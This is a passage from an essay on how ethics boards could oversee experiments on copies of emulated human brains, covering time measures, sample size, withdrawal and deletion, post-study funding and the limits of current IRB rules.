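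If clock time were the right measure, the copies' total exposure would be 1,000 × 30 days, or about 82 years instead of 8,200. The laboratory could then reduce the harm of a painful test a hundredfold by running it a hundred times faster. Mogensen finds clock time more plausible than it first seems, but thinks it possible that neither measure is fundamental.

This argument is mainly about sensations, but much of what a copy could lose is not a sensation. In 3,000 subjective days it could forget its friends' voices, lose the habit of making its own decisions and change its mind about the experiment many times. Those risks grow with the amount of thinking a copy does, however fast the computer runs. A board should therefore keep subjective time as its main measure and also record clock time.

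Clock time would matter more if early emulations ran slowly. Bradley and Saad mention a human-scale simulation of the cerebellum, a part of the brain involved in movement, that ran 600 times slower than the activity it modelled. At that speed, a limit of 90 subjective days would permit a run of nearly 148 years. If pain counts by clock time, a headache that felt one minute long would count as ten hours. A cautious board would limit both subjective time and clock time.

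### How much a thousand copies can prove

A thousand copies of one brain reveal little about people in general, and a formula from survey statistics shows how little. Statisticians use it when they interview many people in the same village, whose answers tend to be alike. If *n* subjects give results that correlate with one another at *r*, their average is as informative as the average of

n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

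independent subjects. Here *r* is the share of the variation between people that comes from which donor the laboratory scanned. Nobody has measured it for emulations, but 0.9 is a reasonable illustration. The effective sample is then

1,000 / (1 + 999 × 0.9) ≈ 1.1.

Making more copies hardly changes this. At *r* = 0.9, ten copies are worth 1.10 independent subjects and a thousand are worth 1.11. Even at *r* = 0.5, the thousand would be worth only about two. A statistician who treated them as 1,000 separate people when *r* was 0.9 would publish a margin of error 30 times too small. To learn how the edit affects people in general, the laboratory would need more donors. Ten donors with one copy each would be worth about nine times as much as the thousand copies, though scanning each additional donor destroys a brain.

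Copies are much better as controls for one another, because the donor's peculiarities cancel out when the laboratory compares edited copies with unedited ones. Suppose the laboratory wants an 80 percent chance of detecting an edit that shifts a trait by half a standard deviation, at the usual 5 percent significance level. It would need about 64 unrelated people in each group, but only about eight copies if they correlate at 0.9. The smaller study, with five edited and five unedited copies, could reliably detect a shift of about 0.64 standard deviations.

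These comparisons work only if the copies cannot influence one another. The copies also need some random variation, since otherwise one unedited copy would be enough.

| | Thousand-copy experiment | Smaller study |
|---|---|---|
| Donors | 1 | 1 |
| Consents needed from copies | 1,000 | 10 |
| Clock time | 30 days | 90 days |
| Longest subjective run | 8.2 years | 90 days |
| Total subjective time | 8,200 years | 2.5 years |
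| Effective sample for people in general, at *r* = 0.9 | 1.11 | 1.10 |

The original design would expose its subjects to more than 3,000 times as much subjective time while adding almost no knowledge about other people. If applicants had to report only the number of donors and the length of the study, it would look like the smaller of the two designs. A board should ask for all six figures and base the level of review on the longest run and the total subjective time.

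### Review and monitoring at 100 times normal speed

Under the Common Rule, studies that require full-board review usually need the board's renewed approval at least once a year. For a copy running at 100 times normal speed, a calendar year is a subjective century, and Emma's makers put her through about 10 million subjective years in less than two calendar years. The thousand-copy experiment would finish long before its first renewal. Other ordinary safeguards would fail in the same way.

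| Gap or deadline | Clock time | Subjective time at 100 times normal speed |
|---|---|---|
| A technician's break | 10 minutes | 17 hours |
| Overnight, 6 p.m. to 8 a.m. | 14 hours | 58 days |
| Weekend, Friday evening to Monday morning | 62 hours | 8½ months |
| US deadline for reporting an unexpected life-threatening drug reaction | 7 days | Nearly 2 years |
| Annual renewal | 1 year | 100 years |

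Hiring more staff would not solve this, because watching even 1 percent of what happened to the thousand copies would take 82 years of continuous viewing. Bostrom and Shulman suggest a digital inspector that would have full access to a computer, report any crime and then discard its memories of the inspection. Such an inspector could keep up with the copies, but if it were an emulation, it would spend eight subjective years watching memory tests and would need protection too. For routine monitoring, the laboratory would do better to use a simpler program that nobody has reason to think is conscious.

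A board could also limit subjective time by requiring new approval after every 90 subjective days a copy runs. At full speed the copies would reach that limit within a day, and the laboratory would have to pause them until the board met. With monthly meetings, the 30-day experiment would take almost three years. The laboratory could object that this delays treatments for patients, although following human volunteers for the same subjective time would take eight years. The pauses would also have a drawback for the copies, who would notice nothing while paused but would find the donor's friends a month older at each restart.

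The second limit would be a cap on copies. For a first comparison, 16 would be enough to detect the half-standard-deviation shift, and the cap should include failed runs, restarts and any duplicates used for error checking. The main objection is that so few copies would miss rare harms. If the edit caused a seizure in one run out of 200, the chance of seeing none in eight edited runs would be

0.995<sup>8</sup> ≈ 0.96.

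A board could raise the cap in stages, as drug trials do, if the earlier copies came to no harm. It would also need to limit total subjective time across all studies that use the same donor's scan. Otherwise the laboratory could divide one large experiment into many small applications, or keep 16 copies running for centuries.

Automatic stopping rules would protect the copies between reviews. The computer should pause any copy that seems severely distressed or asks to stop, and pause all of them whenever no human monitor is on duty. If one edited copy suffers a serious injury, the computer should pause every copy with the same edit, because such similar copies may well be injured in the same way.

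False alarms could make these rules unworkable at the original scale. Suppose the program wrongly detects distress in each copy once every 100 subjective days. A thousand copies at full speed would set off 1,000 false alarms a day, and the staff would be tempted to make the program less sensitive. Sixteen copies at normal speed would set off about one every six days, and a technician could investigate each one properly.

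The program could also miss real distress, especially if the edit changed how a copy expressed it, so the board would still need outsiders to interview the copies regularly. If the computer pauses a copy in the middle of a panic, the copy will still be panicking when it starts again, so the laboratory should restart it at normal speed, with somebody there to talk to it.

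## Withdrawal, deletion and what is owed after an experiment

A copy that asks to stop may want only to skip the afternoon's tests, or it may want never to run again. Nobody confuses these requests in human volunteers, who go home when they leave a study. A copy exists only on the laboratory's computers, so the technicians must still decide what to do with it after it withdraws.

### The right to leave

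*The Nuremberg Code* gives the subject the liberty to end an experiment that has become unbearable (point 9) and the scientist the duty to stop a dangerous one (point 10). In both cases it assumes that the subject will still be alive afterwards. The quickest way to end an experiment on an emulation is to shut down the program, but that might cause the death that point 10 is meant to prevent. A board should therefore read both points as requiring the laboratory to stop its tests and edits but keep the emulation running.

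The Declaration of Helsinki goes further and lets participants withdraw at any time without reprisal. Deleting or shelving a copy because it had withdrawn would be a reprisal, even if the laboratory said it only needed the processors.

Saved states complicate a copy's withdrawal from an experiment. Researchers in ordinary trials may usually keep the data they collected before a subject withdrew, since removing every dropout's data would make the results misleading. That is reasonable for a copy's test scores, but a state saved before the copy withdrew would let the laboratory restart the same mind and continue testing. Erasing the state may also be wrong, because the copy might want it as a backup. In Schwitzgebel's *Backup and Death for Humanlike AI*, a villain secretly deletes a conscious robot's backup. Schwitzgebel thinks the villain has wronged her by putting her at risk, even if she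 never needs the backup. An outside trustee could hold these states and release them only to the copy. But one copy's withdrawal can't settle what happens to the state from which all 1,000 copies started, because the other 999 share it.

The Declaration of Helsinki also requires researchers to ensure "appropriate compensation and treatment" for participants harmed by a study. For research above minimal risk, the Common Rule requires only that researchers tell subjects in advance whether any compensation or treatment is available. Money would be of limited use to an injured copy, but it could buy running time or an independent attempt at repair. Restoring the copy to its state before the injury would create a subject who did not remember being hurt and so would not know it had a claim. Somebody outside the laboratory should keep records of the injury and of any promises made to the copy.

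Helsinki's rule on care after a trial fits emulations badly. Sponsors and researchers must arrange in advance for participants to keep receiving an intervention they still need, if the trial has shown it to be beneficial and reasonably safe. In the thousand-copy experiment, the intervention is the memory change, not the computer that runs the copies. The laboratory could therefore obey the rule by letting the copies keep their better memories and then switching them all off. Any duty to keep them running must have another basis, most plausibly the laboratory's decision to create people who could not live anywhere else.

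### Five ways to end a study

Whether switching off a copy kills it depends partly on what death is. *What Does Artificial Life Tell Us About Death?* (2009) suggests that if life is a process, death is the irreversible end of that process. Irreversibility matters a great deal for software because its organisation is easy to preserve. The philosopher Thomas Nagel argued in 1970 that death is bad because it deprives people of the good things they would otherwise have had. The table applies both ideas to a copy at the end of the experiment.

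| Outcome | Closest human event | Is it death, if death is irreversible? | Loss on the deprivation view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continued running, outside the laboratory's control | Discharge | No | None |
| Pause with a restart date | Sleep or anaesthesia | No | Small, though friends grow older |
| Storage without a date | Abandonment | Not while somebody can restart it | The copy's whole future, if nobody does |
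| Restoring an earlier state | Amnesia, or the death of the later self | Only for what happened after the save | The lost years, or more if the restored copy is somebody else |
| Deletion of the copy and its saved states | Death | Yes | The copy's whole future |

Letting a copy keep running counts as discharging it only if it moves to a computer that the experimenters do not control. If it stays on the laboratory's cluster, it is more like a patient who has recovered but may not leave the ward.

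Surgeons already do something like pausing an emulation when they cool a patient's brain until its activity stops. *Killed by Bad Philosophy* describes an operation in which this lasts an hour. Most people would call that a dangerous sleep. But technicians who have paused a thousand copies could more easily forget them, because surgeons have a patient on the table and a strong reason to finish the operation.

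Boards should therefore watch most closely for indefinite storage. It would be cheap, and nobody would have to decide to kill anyone. The files might decay, or the laboratory might close, leaving no machine that could run them. The copies would then be dead, and perhaps nobody could say when they had died. On the deprivation view the date hardly matters, because a copy that nobody ever restarts loses the same future as a deleted one. In Gizmodo's *Would it be evil to build a functional brain inside a computer?*, Sandberg asks whether people should pull the plug on an emulation that cannot express its wishes or "store it indefinitely". Storage is easiest to defend for an emulation with a painful fault that nobody can yet repair. Even then, a named person outside the laboratory should have to review the case regularly and have the power to restart the emulation.

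Schwitzgebel treats death as a matter of degree when someone is restored from an earlier state. In one example, a robot called Shriya dies in a parachuting accident and her friends restore her from a five-month-old backup, so her loss resembles amnesia. The loss would be greater if the backup were ten years old, and much more like ordinary death if it came from when she was five. If the laboratory kept only the starting state of the thousand copies, each would lose more than eight years of its life, which is closest to the ten-year case.

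A copy might also ask for deletion. Competent patients may refuse a ventilator, and a copy could reasonably claim the same right to refuse the computation that keeps it running. But it might be asking because the edit had made it despair, or because it thought the staff wanted the processors back, so the laboratory could first offer a pause of agreed length or a period of running elsewhere with no tests. If the copy still asked for deletion, keeping it running would be hard to justify.

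### Deleting one copy while another continues

Suppose the laboratory keeps copy 1 and deletes the other 999. In *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson argues that irreversibly destroying knowledge, thoughts and perspectives is wrong, except possibly when their owner does it. Destroying them is worse the more valuable they are, the longer they took to create and the harder they are to replace. Under this principle, deleting the last copy of an emulation should be prosecuted as murder. Aaronson compares deleting any other copy to property damage because it can be restored from a backup. A court could apply this principle without knowing whether emulations are conscious.

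Most of the deletions in the thousand-copy experiment would be serious by Aaronson's standard, because copies that have spent eight years apart are not backups of each other. The exception for owners also needs care, because a laboratory that legally owned the files could claim it.

The principle also measures the wrong loss. Killing a hermit is murder even if his memories are worth little to anyone else, so deleting 999 copies who spent years repeating word lists could still wrong them, even if their memories are worth very little to society. On the deprivation view, copy 2 loses its own future, and copy 1's survival doesn't give it back. Bradley and Saad add that death might be a far greater loss for an emulation than for a human being, because the emulation could otherwise have lived indefinitely.

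Even under the memory-based view of identity that McKenzie and colleagues mention, the laboratory would have to preserve what each of the 999 remembered before deleting them.

Aaronson's argument does succeed for duplicates that have never run separately, so technicians could move an emulation to another computer. They would pause it, send its state to the new computer, check the file, start it there and erase the old file, which contains nothing that the running copy lacks. If they left the original running during the transfer, even for an hour, there would be two people, and the technicians would need the original's consent before deleting it.

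An emulation might volunteer for a lethal experiment because it has a backup. Live Science calls the morality of this an open question, and quotes Sandberg's view that such "partial deaths" do not seem as bad as ordinary ones. But the emulation in the experiment may change its mind when the pain starts. The right to withdraw would not protect it if leaving still meant deletion, so it would need a guarantee that it could leave at any moment and keep running.

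A laboratory that had treated its copies badly could say that deletion was a mercy. Bradley and Saad think this may be the best defence available to Emma's makers, but point out that it works only if they admit the other harms. It would also be a poor reason to delete the copies rather than move them somewhere better.

### Retired research chimpanzees

American law already promises lifelong care to one group of research subjects, government-owned chimpanzees that laboratories no longer need. The CHIMP Act of 2000 set up a federal sanctuary for them and forbids killing them except in their own interest. The National Institutes of Health (NIH) first awarded the sanctuary contract in 2002, to Chimp Haven, a non-profit in Louisiana, according to NIH's *Chimpanzee Management Program*. The National Center for Research Resources' *Chimpanzee Management Program* put the cost of the first ten years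 at about $19 million for the government and $4 million for Chimp Haven.

Chimpanzees' retirement from research was not secure at first. The Scientist's *Chimps semi-retired* reported a legal provision that would let researchers recall some of the animals. Congress removed that provision in 2007. Money later ran short, and Akst reported in *Chimp Retirement on Hold* that 60 chimpanzees had to wait because the law capped sanctuary spending at $30 million and Congress had not yet changed the law.

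NIH promised in 2015 to retire every chimpanzee it owned. In 2019 it stopped moving animals from a facility at Alamogordo, New Mexico, because of concerns about their health. A federal judge ruled in 2022 that this was unlawful, according to NAVS's *Helping Chimps Start a New Chapter*. Chimp Haven's *Media Kit* (2026) records that the last of the Alamogordo animals arrived at the sanctuary in 2025. Keeping them in New Mexico was more expensive, according to Rise for Animals, a campaign group, which compares an NIH estimate of $129 a day for each animal there with $52 in the sanctuary.

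In November 2026 NIH announced that it would also move its last chimpanzees out of a research centre in Texas. Newsroom America's *NIH to Move Last Remaining Owned Chimpanzees* (2026) says the transfers should begin in early 2027, more than 11 years after the promise. Prada (2026), in *America's Last NIH Research Chimps Are Retiring*, counts 33 animals.

The chimpanzees had a statute and campaigners willing to sue, yet some waited more than a decade to move to their sanctuary. Kathleen Conlee, who campaigned for their release, told Michigan Public (2022) that she believed the laboratory caretakers cared about them, so the delay was not necessarily due to callousness. NIH decided which animals were fit to travel, and moving an old, sick chimpanzee is dangerous. A laboratory would have less excuse for keeping a copy, because a transfer would not strain the copy, and it could say whether it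 wanted to go.

### Implants that lost their makers

Companies have abandoned even people with neural implants, who can consent, sue and speak to journalists. Second Sight sold a retinal implant called the Argus II, which gave blind people rough vision through a camera mounted on glasses. It cost about $150,000, not including surgery, and more than 350 people received one. The company stopped making it in 2019 and laid off most of its staff in 2020, when it nearly went bankrupt. Users whose equipment failed could no longer count on repairs or spare parts, and some went blind again.

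Autonomic Technologies, which made an implant to treat cluster headaches, collapsed in 2019 and left more than 700 users without support. One of them, a German electrical engineer, kept his implant working by repairing it himself.

The closest parallel to a copy at the end of a study is the case of Rita Leggett, an Australian woman with severe epilepsy. She joined a trial of a brain implant that warned her when a seizure was likely, and came to feel that the device was part of her. When the manufacturer, NeuroVista, ran out of money, she and her husband offered to remortgage their house to keep the implant, but it was removed against her wishes.

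These companies made people dependent on a product without setting aside enough money to support it if the business failed, though none set out to harm its users. A copy would be worse off than any of these users, since it could not repair its own computer and would lose everything if the computer stopped. Before a laboratory starts its first copy, a board should therefore ask it to give an outside body the software, the documentation and enough money to run the copies.

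### The bill for a thousand copies

The amount of money depends on how long the laboratory is obliged to keep its copies running. Nobody can estimate the price of running a human emulation, but the computing required can be compared with what the experiment uses, which is about 8,200 copy-years. A copy-year is the computing needed to run one copy for one year at normal speed. Keeping all 1,000 copies running at normal speed afterwards would need only 1 percent of the laboratory's cluster, because they ran 100 times faster during the experiment.

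If the cost of computing fell by 20 percent a year, running them for ever would cost

1,000 × (1 + 0.8 + 0.8<sup>2</sup> + …) = 1,000 / (1 − 0.8) = 5,000 copy-years

at the first year's prices, or about 60 percent of what the experiment had cost to compute. If prices never fell and the laboratory instead invested a fund that earned 3 percent a year after inflation, it would need about 33,000 copy-years' worth of money, or four times the cost of the experiment. These figures leave out buildings, staff and repairs. They do suggest that a laboratory able to afford the experiment could not easily plead that keeping its subjects alive was impossible.

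A prepaid fund is the simplest way to secure that money. The laboratory would pay it to a trustee before the first run. Patients could object that this makes research more expensive and delays treatments. The fund could also run out if electricity prices rose or the trustee invested badly, so it would need insurance or a public guarantee. If that also failed, running each copy for one month a year would cut the computing cost to a twelfth. BioEdge raises the possibility that emulations might demand a right to be run from time to time. This schedule would satisfy such a right, but a copy's biological friends would age a year for each month it lived.

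Merging the copies' memories into one emulation might avoid the expense of running all 1,000, but nobody knows how to do it. Each copy's synapses have changed in their own way for eight years, and averaging them could destroy the memories it was meant to save. The merged emulation would have to hold 8,200 years of experience in a brain built for one lifetime, and reconcile a copy that had come to trust the technicians with one that hated them. Bradley and Saad allow that a person may survive some kinds of fusion, and anyone who thinks identity consists in memories could see merging as survival for everyone. But if each copy is a separate person, merging ends 1,000 lives and creates one. It would also be another experimental edit, which any copy could refuse.

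Before a laboratory starts any copies, a board could limit their number to what the laboratory's fund can support. The chimpanzee programme provides a precedent. NCRR decided that it could not afford to support further breeding but would honour its commitments to the animals it already had. One objection to such a limit is that the laboratory would reuse the same few copies in study after study, so it should have to ask for their consent again each time.

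Assuming prices fall, running the smaller study's ten copies permanently would cost as much as about 50 copy-years of computing. That is 20 times the computing in the study itself, so most of the budget would go on looking after the subjects once the research was over.

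## Which ethics boards could review such research, and how well they would work

A prepaid fund, a cap on copies or a binding refusal would protect emulations only if a board had the power to impose it. American researchers have to apply to an ethics board only if they have federal funding, are testing a drug or device that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates, or work at an institution that requires it. A company with enough money could avoid all three conditions.

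### What triggers a review

In most states, the company could avoid the funding condition by paying for the experiment itself. Maryland applies the federal rules to all research on human subjects, but the company could run the experiment on computers outside Maryland.

The FDA would get involved if the company wanted to sell a drug that had the same effect as the memory edit. Even then, an ethics board might not review the research on the copies. Since 2022, federal law has let drug companies use computer models in place of animal tests, and it classes tests on these models as nonclinical. The company could submit the results from its thousand copies as nonclinical data, and an ethics board would not hear of the project until the drug was ready to test on biological volunteers.

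*On the Ethics of Facebook and Drawing the Right Conclusions* (Social Science Space, 2014) notes that many universities extend the Common Rule to all their research on people, but they do so by choice. *Science Is the Thing* (Morris, Jussim and colleagues, 2025), a critical review of ethics boards, cites a 2006 count of at least 174 institutions that had declined to promise the government that they would apply the rule to research without federal funding. A company has such a policy only if it writes one, and it can change it when a project runs into trouble.

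Facebook ran the best-known experiment to escape review in this way. To see whether emotions spread from person to person, the company altered the News Feeds of nearly 700,000 users without telling them, according to *Participatory approaches should be used to address the ethics of social media*. Users who saw fewer negative posts then wrote slightly more positive words and slightly fewer negative ones, according to Bit by Bit's *Emotional Contagion*. The users had agreed only to the standard terms of service.

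One of the researchers on the Facebook study was a professor at Cornell University, which has an ethics board. In a statement reproduced in *Parsing The Facebook Study's Authorship and Review*, Cornell explained that the professor had seen only the results, not the data, so the board had decided that he was not directly engaged in human research. The journal that published the study in 2014 had a policy of following the Common Rule, but its editors later acknowledged in a notice quoted by Retraction Watch that Facebook, as a private company, had no obligation to comply. According to *Three Letters About the Facebook Study* (2014), Cornell's latest agreement with the government covered only federally funded research.

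An emulation laboratory could divide its work the same way. Company technicians would run and edit the copies, and a university psychologist would receive a table of memory scores. The psychologist's board could decide that the university had done no human research, and the company would have no board. A journal might refuse the paper, but only after the copies had lived through their eight years, and a company that meant to sell the edit might prefer not to publish.

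### Work that does not count as research

The Common Rule defines research as a systematic investigation "designed to develop or contribute to generalizable knowledge", so the company could say that it was only testing a product. It could also argue that the results hardly generalise because a thousand copies of one donor reveal so little about anyone else, which is the experiment's main scientific weakness. A board should reject that argument if the company plans to use the edit on other emulations, but the company would first have to submit the experiment for review.

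Hospitals already have trouble deciding what counts as research. A ward that changes its hand-washing routine and counts infections is improving its own care, but if the staff also want to show other hospitals what works, they may be doing research. *Human subjects protection issues in QUERI implementation research* treats whether such projects are research as the defining issue for their ethics review. The Common Rule, as published by HHS, also excludes some activities from its definition of research, including authorised operations in support of intelligence, defence and other national security missions. An army that experimented on emulated soldiers could try to claim that exclusion.

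The nearest current case is the cognitive digital twin, a computer model of how a particular person thinks, built from data such as emails, therapy notes and phone use. *Cognitive Digital Twins* (Bonagiri, Sepúlveda-Arias and colleagues, 2026) describes a clinic that models Diego, a fictional patient with depression and anxiety. Before changing his treatment, his therapists simulate how he would react if they involved his family or sent him a blunt message about avoidance. The clinic would call this treatment planning, an employer that simulated a worker's burnout would call it management, and neither would need approval from an ethics board. Bonagiri and colleagues want such high-risk simulations to get independent review in proportion to the risk, even where the law does not class them as research.

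They describe a danger to Diego, whose therapists might trust the model's prediction over his own account. They do not assume that a twin is conscious. The case for reviewing experiments on an emulation, whatever the laboratory calls them, is stronger because the emulation might also be harmed.

They also argue that whether a system needs oversight should depend on what it does, not on whether the vendor calls it a digital twin. A similar rule could require review whenever anyone edited, restored or deleted a human emulation, unless the emulation had asked for this for its own benefit. The rule would also cover routine repairs, so the board could approve a standard list of them in advance and check afterwards that the laboratory had kept to it.

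### Who would sit on the board

An American ethics board needs at least five members, including one scientist, one nonscientist and one person with no connection to the institution. A majority of members must attend, including at least one nonscientist, and a majority of those present can approve a study. A company that set up its own board could therefore fill four of the five seats with employees. Three of those employees, including a nonscientist, could meet without the outsider and approve 8,200 subjective years of experiments with two votes.

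Board members may not review a project in which they have a conflicting interest, but working for the same institution does not automatically count as one. *Does Current IRB System Ensure Ethical Research* quotes advice that members should step aside when they have a conflict under their institution's definition, so a company with its own board would decide what counts as a conflict. After the outcry over its experiment, Facebook set up an internal review group staffed by its own employees.

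Hiring a board from outside the research institution would not fully remove conflicts of interest. These boards, which regulators call independent, are usually businesses that depend on fees from the companies whose studies they review. They reviewed 25 percent of research on certain experimental drugs in 2012 and 48 percent in 2021, according to *Institutional Review Boards* (2023) by GAO, the audit agency of the US Congress. Senator Warren's office (2023) argued that private-equity takeovers had made their conflicts of interest worse. For research on emulations, a public body could collect the fee and choose the board, so that a laboratory could not switch to a more lenient one.

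The board would also need someone who could judge an emulation's fidelity from its code and scan, and a clinician who could recognise distress in a subject without a body. At first, nearly everyone with the technical knowledge would work for an emulation laboratory or hope to. The Common Rule lets boards invite outside experts who advise but do not vote, a suitable role for these specialists. The representative of emulations should have a vote and should not depend on the laboratory for the computing time it needs to run.

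Few institutions could find all these people, which is a reason to have one national board. Since January 2020, most federally funded studies with several American sites have had to use a single board. *Resources to assist in the transition to a single IRB model* cites a worry that when many local boards review the same study, each may leave the responsibility to the others. But *Pediatric specific challenges of the single institutional review board mandate* reports that there is little data showing the benefits of single boards. A national emulation board's mistakes would also spread further, since a laboratory that persuaded it once could rely on the decision everywhere.

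### Powers and logs

Boards already have considerable formal power. They can approve a study, require changes or reject it, and officials at the institution cannot overrule a rejection. They can suspend a study that causes unexpected serious harm. They may also observe the consent process and the research, or have someone else do so, though in ordinary research they mostly rely on what investigators tell them.

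A board could not rely on the investigators' account of an emulation study, because a technician could restart a copy overnight and leave no visible trace. The outside log that guards against repeated requests for consent would therefore have to record every start, pause, edit, restoration, deletion and change of speed. Bonagiri and colleagues propose similar logs for digital twins, recording the version of the model, the instructions it received, who approved its use and what the institution did with the result. To make the log hard to falsify, the emulation's software could be designed to run only after sending an entry to the outside keeper. A laboratory with full control of its machines might still disable that check, so inspectors would have to compare the log with the electricity and processor time the laboratory used.

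The log should record the operators' actions but not the copy's thoughts. A complete record of those thoughts would help an inspector find hidden suffering, but would also let anyone with access read the copy's mind. The copy could decide whether to permit fuller monitoring.

Institutions have to keep research records for only three years after a study ends, but a copy might want to complain a century later, so the keeper should hold the log for as long as any copy or saved state exists. Investigators normally need a board's approval before they change a study, but they may act at once to remove an immediate hazard to a subject. This rule already suits emulations, since a technician could pause a copy in agony without waiting for the board.

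### Other models of oversight

Governments and scientists have set up other kinds of oversight for subjects that cannot consent or whose status people dispute. The table compares them with an ordinary ethics board.

| Model | What it could offer emulations | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Ethics board | Consent and the right to withdraw | Misses private research, and copies may not count as human subjects |
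| Animal care committee | Regular inspections and a search for less painful methods | Gives the subject no right to refuse |
| Stem-cell oversight committee | Review without first deciding whether the material is a person | Relies mostly on guidelines and funders' conditions |
| Licensing authority | Control of private laboratories, with criminal penalties | Industry may capture it, or move abroad |

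Animal care committees in the United States must include a veterinarian and someone from outside the institution, and unlike ethics boards, they inspect laboratories every six months. Their subjects need not be legal persons, so such a committee could protect emulations even in Utah, which bars legal personhood for artificial intelligence. But its members ask only whether the science justifies the pain and whether the researchers could reduce it. They would have no reason to ask a copy with an adult's mind whether it consented.

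Stem-cell committees are a closer precedent, because scientists created them for material that fell outside the existing rules. In 2005 the US National Academies recommended that institutions set up these committees for work on human embryonic stem cells, much of which had no human subject in the legal sense. The Academies' guidelines sorted experiments into those that could go ahead once the committee was notified, those that needed its full review, and those that nobody should do yet. Similar guidelines for emulations might require only notification for insects and full review for non-human mammals, and rule out human emulations until the animal work was well advanced.

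Only a licensing authority would reliably cover privately funded companies. Britain has had one for human embryos since 1991, the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority. Anyone who experiments on an embryo without its licence commits a crime, whoever pays for the work. Most of its members must come from outside medicine and embryo research. British law set up this system without declaring embryos to be persons. Researchers may not keep an embryo for more than 14 days, which gives the authority a clear limit to enforce. Nobody has found a similarly clear limit for emulations, so an authority overseeing them would have to use its own judgement more often, and companies would have more to gain from influencing it.

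The best arrangement would probably combine a licensing authority with an ethics board. The authority would license the laboratory, its computers and its storage of saved states, and the board would review each experiment and protect each copy's consent.

### Whether boards protect anyone

All of this assumes that boards work, and the evidence for that is thin. GAO found in 2023 that the federal agencies overseeing about 2,300 American boards had never assessed how well the boards protected subjects, partly because there were no validated measures. It is much harder to count the injuries a board prevented than the days it took to review a study. Board members also have difficulty measuring how well boards work, which *Institutional Review Board Assessment* attributes to the complexity of reviews and the subjectivity of the decisions.

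Regulators also do not often check whether boards follow the rules. The HHS office for human research protections aims for three or four routine inspections a year, and the FDA averaged 133 a year between 2010 and 2021. At that combined rate, visiting each board once would take about 17 years. The FDA has since said it will inspect independent boards at least every five years. In December 2025, HHS said staff cuts were slowing its work on inspections. HHS also gathered experts to discuss how to measure boards' effectiveness, and GAO closed its recommendation on the subject, although HHS had adopted no new measure.

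*The IRB Reliance Exchange (IREx)* cites research showing that boards reviewing the same study often vary widely and contradict one another. In 2003 Rita McWilliams and colleagues reported how 31 boards had handled one genetic study. Some used a quick procedure meant for low-risk research while others required a full meeting, and the number of consent forms they required ranged from one to four. Animal care committees may be no more consistent. When Scott Plous and Harold Herzog had committees re-review 150 proposals that other committees had already judged, the two sets of decisions agreed about as often as chance would predict.

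If ethics boards disagree, a laboratory has a reason to try several until one approves its study. In 2009 federal investigators posed as a medical device company and submitted a proposal for a dangerous study of a surgical gel to three commercial boards. Two rejected it and the third approved it.

Morris and colleagues think that boards now practise "hyper-protectionism", which harms science far more than it benefits subjects. Peggy Mason, a neurobiologist and co-author, wanted to test the nerves of students struck by lightning on a hiking trip, but did not get approval while the students were still available. One of Mason's subjects, Kim, who cannot feel touch, wanted scientific papers to use her real name, but a board insisted on initials that were not hers.

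The most interesting evidence that Morris and colleagues cite is an experiment with mock ethics boards by David Levari and colleagues. As the experimenters made unethical proposals rarer, the reviewers kept rejecting about the same share of proposals, apparently by widening their idea of what was unethical. Morris and colleagues conclude that boards keep finding harm as real dangers decline. But if reviewers judge each proposal against the others they have seen, a board that reviewed only alarming experiments on emulations might also start to find some of them ordinary.

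Morris and colleagues propose ten principles called the Mudd Code. Boards would deliberate in public, sign their comments, finish within three weeks, and give the greatest possible weight to a subject's informed preferences. A science advocate would attend every meeting. Public deliberation would be valuable for emulation research because outsiders would otherwise know almost nothing about it. Deferring to the subject is riskier when the laboratory can choose or edit the mind that expresses the preference.

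Most of their cases come from their own careers, and they don't estimate how much harm boards prevent. They point out that between 1980 and 2021, more than 15,000 people took part in trials that deliberately infected volunteers, and none died. A defender of boards could cite the same figure, since ethics boards had presumably approved most of those trials. Defenders could also reply that the main benefit may be invisible, because researchers who know that a board will read their plans may never propose the worst ones. Some disagreement between boards may be reasonable when one hospital's patients are sicker or poorer than another's.

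These replies show that boards could be doing good, though nobody has measured how much. The replies are stronger for emulations than for questionnaires, because a wrong approval could take eight years from each of a thousand copies, while an unnecessary delay would lose a psychologist a term's data. Even an objection that sounds petty in ordinary research can become serious. When Evan Morris applied to be a subject in his own brain-imaging study, his board asked how an investigator would obtain consent from himself. He thought this showed that the board had confused procedure with principle. The question would have been a good one if he had planned to become an emulation donor, because his copies would have undergone the experiment.

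### Whether to extend oversight to artificial minds

The philosopher John Basl argued in 2013 that research on artificial consciousness needs oversight. He noted that scientists who study animals have to follow rules designed to protect their subjects, while scientists who try to build conscious machines do not, and that without oversight and training they are less likely to think about a subject's welfare. This argument holds even if boards sometimes make bad decisions, because having to describe an experiment from the copy's point of view might stop a laboratory from running a thousand copies when ten would be enough.

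Chomanski, who quotes Basl, sees little solid evidence that ethics boards would protect emulations, because one critic he cites thinks that boards have a poor record and others say that there are no workable criteria for judging them. He draws a similar lesson from child protection, where several studies found that compulsory reporting and official investigations had no effect on children's well-being. Children also have parents who usually love them, while an emulation may have nobody. He doubts that democratic control would help, since most voters know little about even basic policy and would be unlikely to look into how the government treated emulations.

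The child-protection studies are a weak guide to how well ethics boards would work, because investigators usually visit a family after something has gone wrong, whereas a board can stop an experiment before it begins. If a lack of evidence is a reason to doubt boards, it is a stronger reason to doubt the competing protection agencies that Chomanski prefers, which nobody has tried. Still, his doubts are a good reason not to rely on a board alone. Letting outsiders sue a laboratory, as he also suggests, would give a copy some protection if the board failed.

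### What organisations in the field have proposed

People who want to build emulations have started to write ethical principles. The Carboncopies Foundation developed its ethics framework with a journal club on consciousness. The framework covers personal identity, moral status, fair access and safety, and calls for oversight mechanisms "before they are needed". The foundation describes it as a living document and invites public comment. The foundation has no authority over any laboratory, and its call for oversight will have little effect until somebody names the overseers and gives them access to the computers.

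Butlin and Lappas propose voluntary principles with a more specific procedure. Organisations would assess their AI systems for consciousness at several stages of development and have independent experts audit the assessments. Vetted experts and authorities could also see technical details withheld from the public, which would let a board examine a saved state. But outside experts have no power to stop a laboratory's research if the laboratory only consults them.

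Other groups are still at the research and discussion stage. *The Vatican, AI Legal Personhood, and Claude's Constitution* (2026) reports several conferences early in the year, including a talk on how the research organisation Eleos studies AI welfare. It also describes how the AI company Anthropic revised one of its safety policies, which critics took as a sign that competition had overridden principle. Whether or not they were right, the revision shows that a company can change commitments it has made only to itself.

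None of these proposals is legally binding. Butlin and Lappas suggest that their principles could be made a condition of funding by investors and other funders. A laboratory that signed a contract on those terms would risk losing its funding if it broke them. A company that funded its own experiment would have no such contract, so only legislation could oblige it to accept a board's decision.
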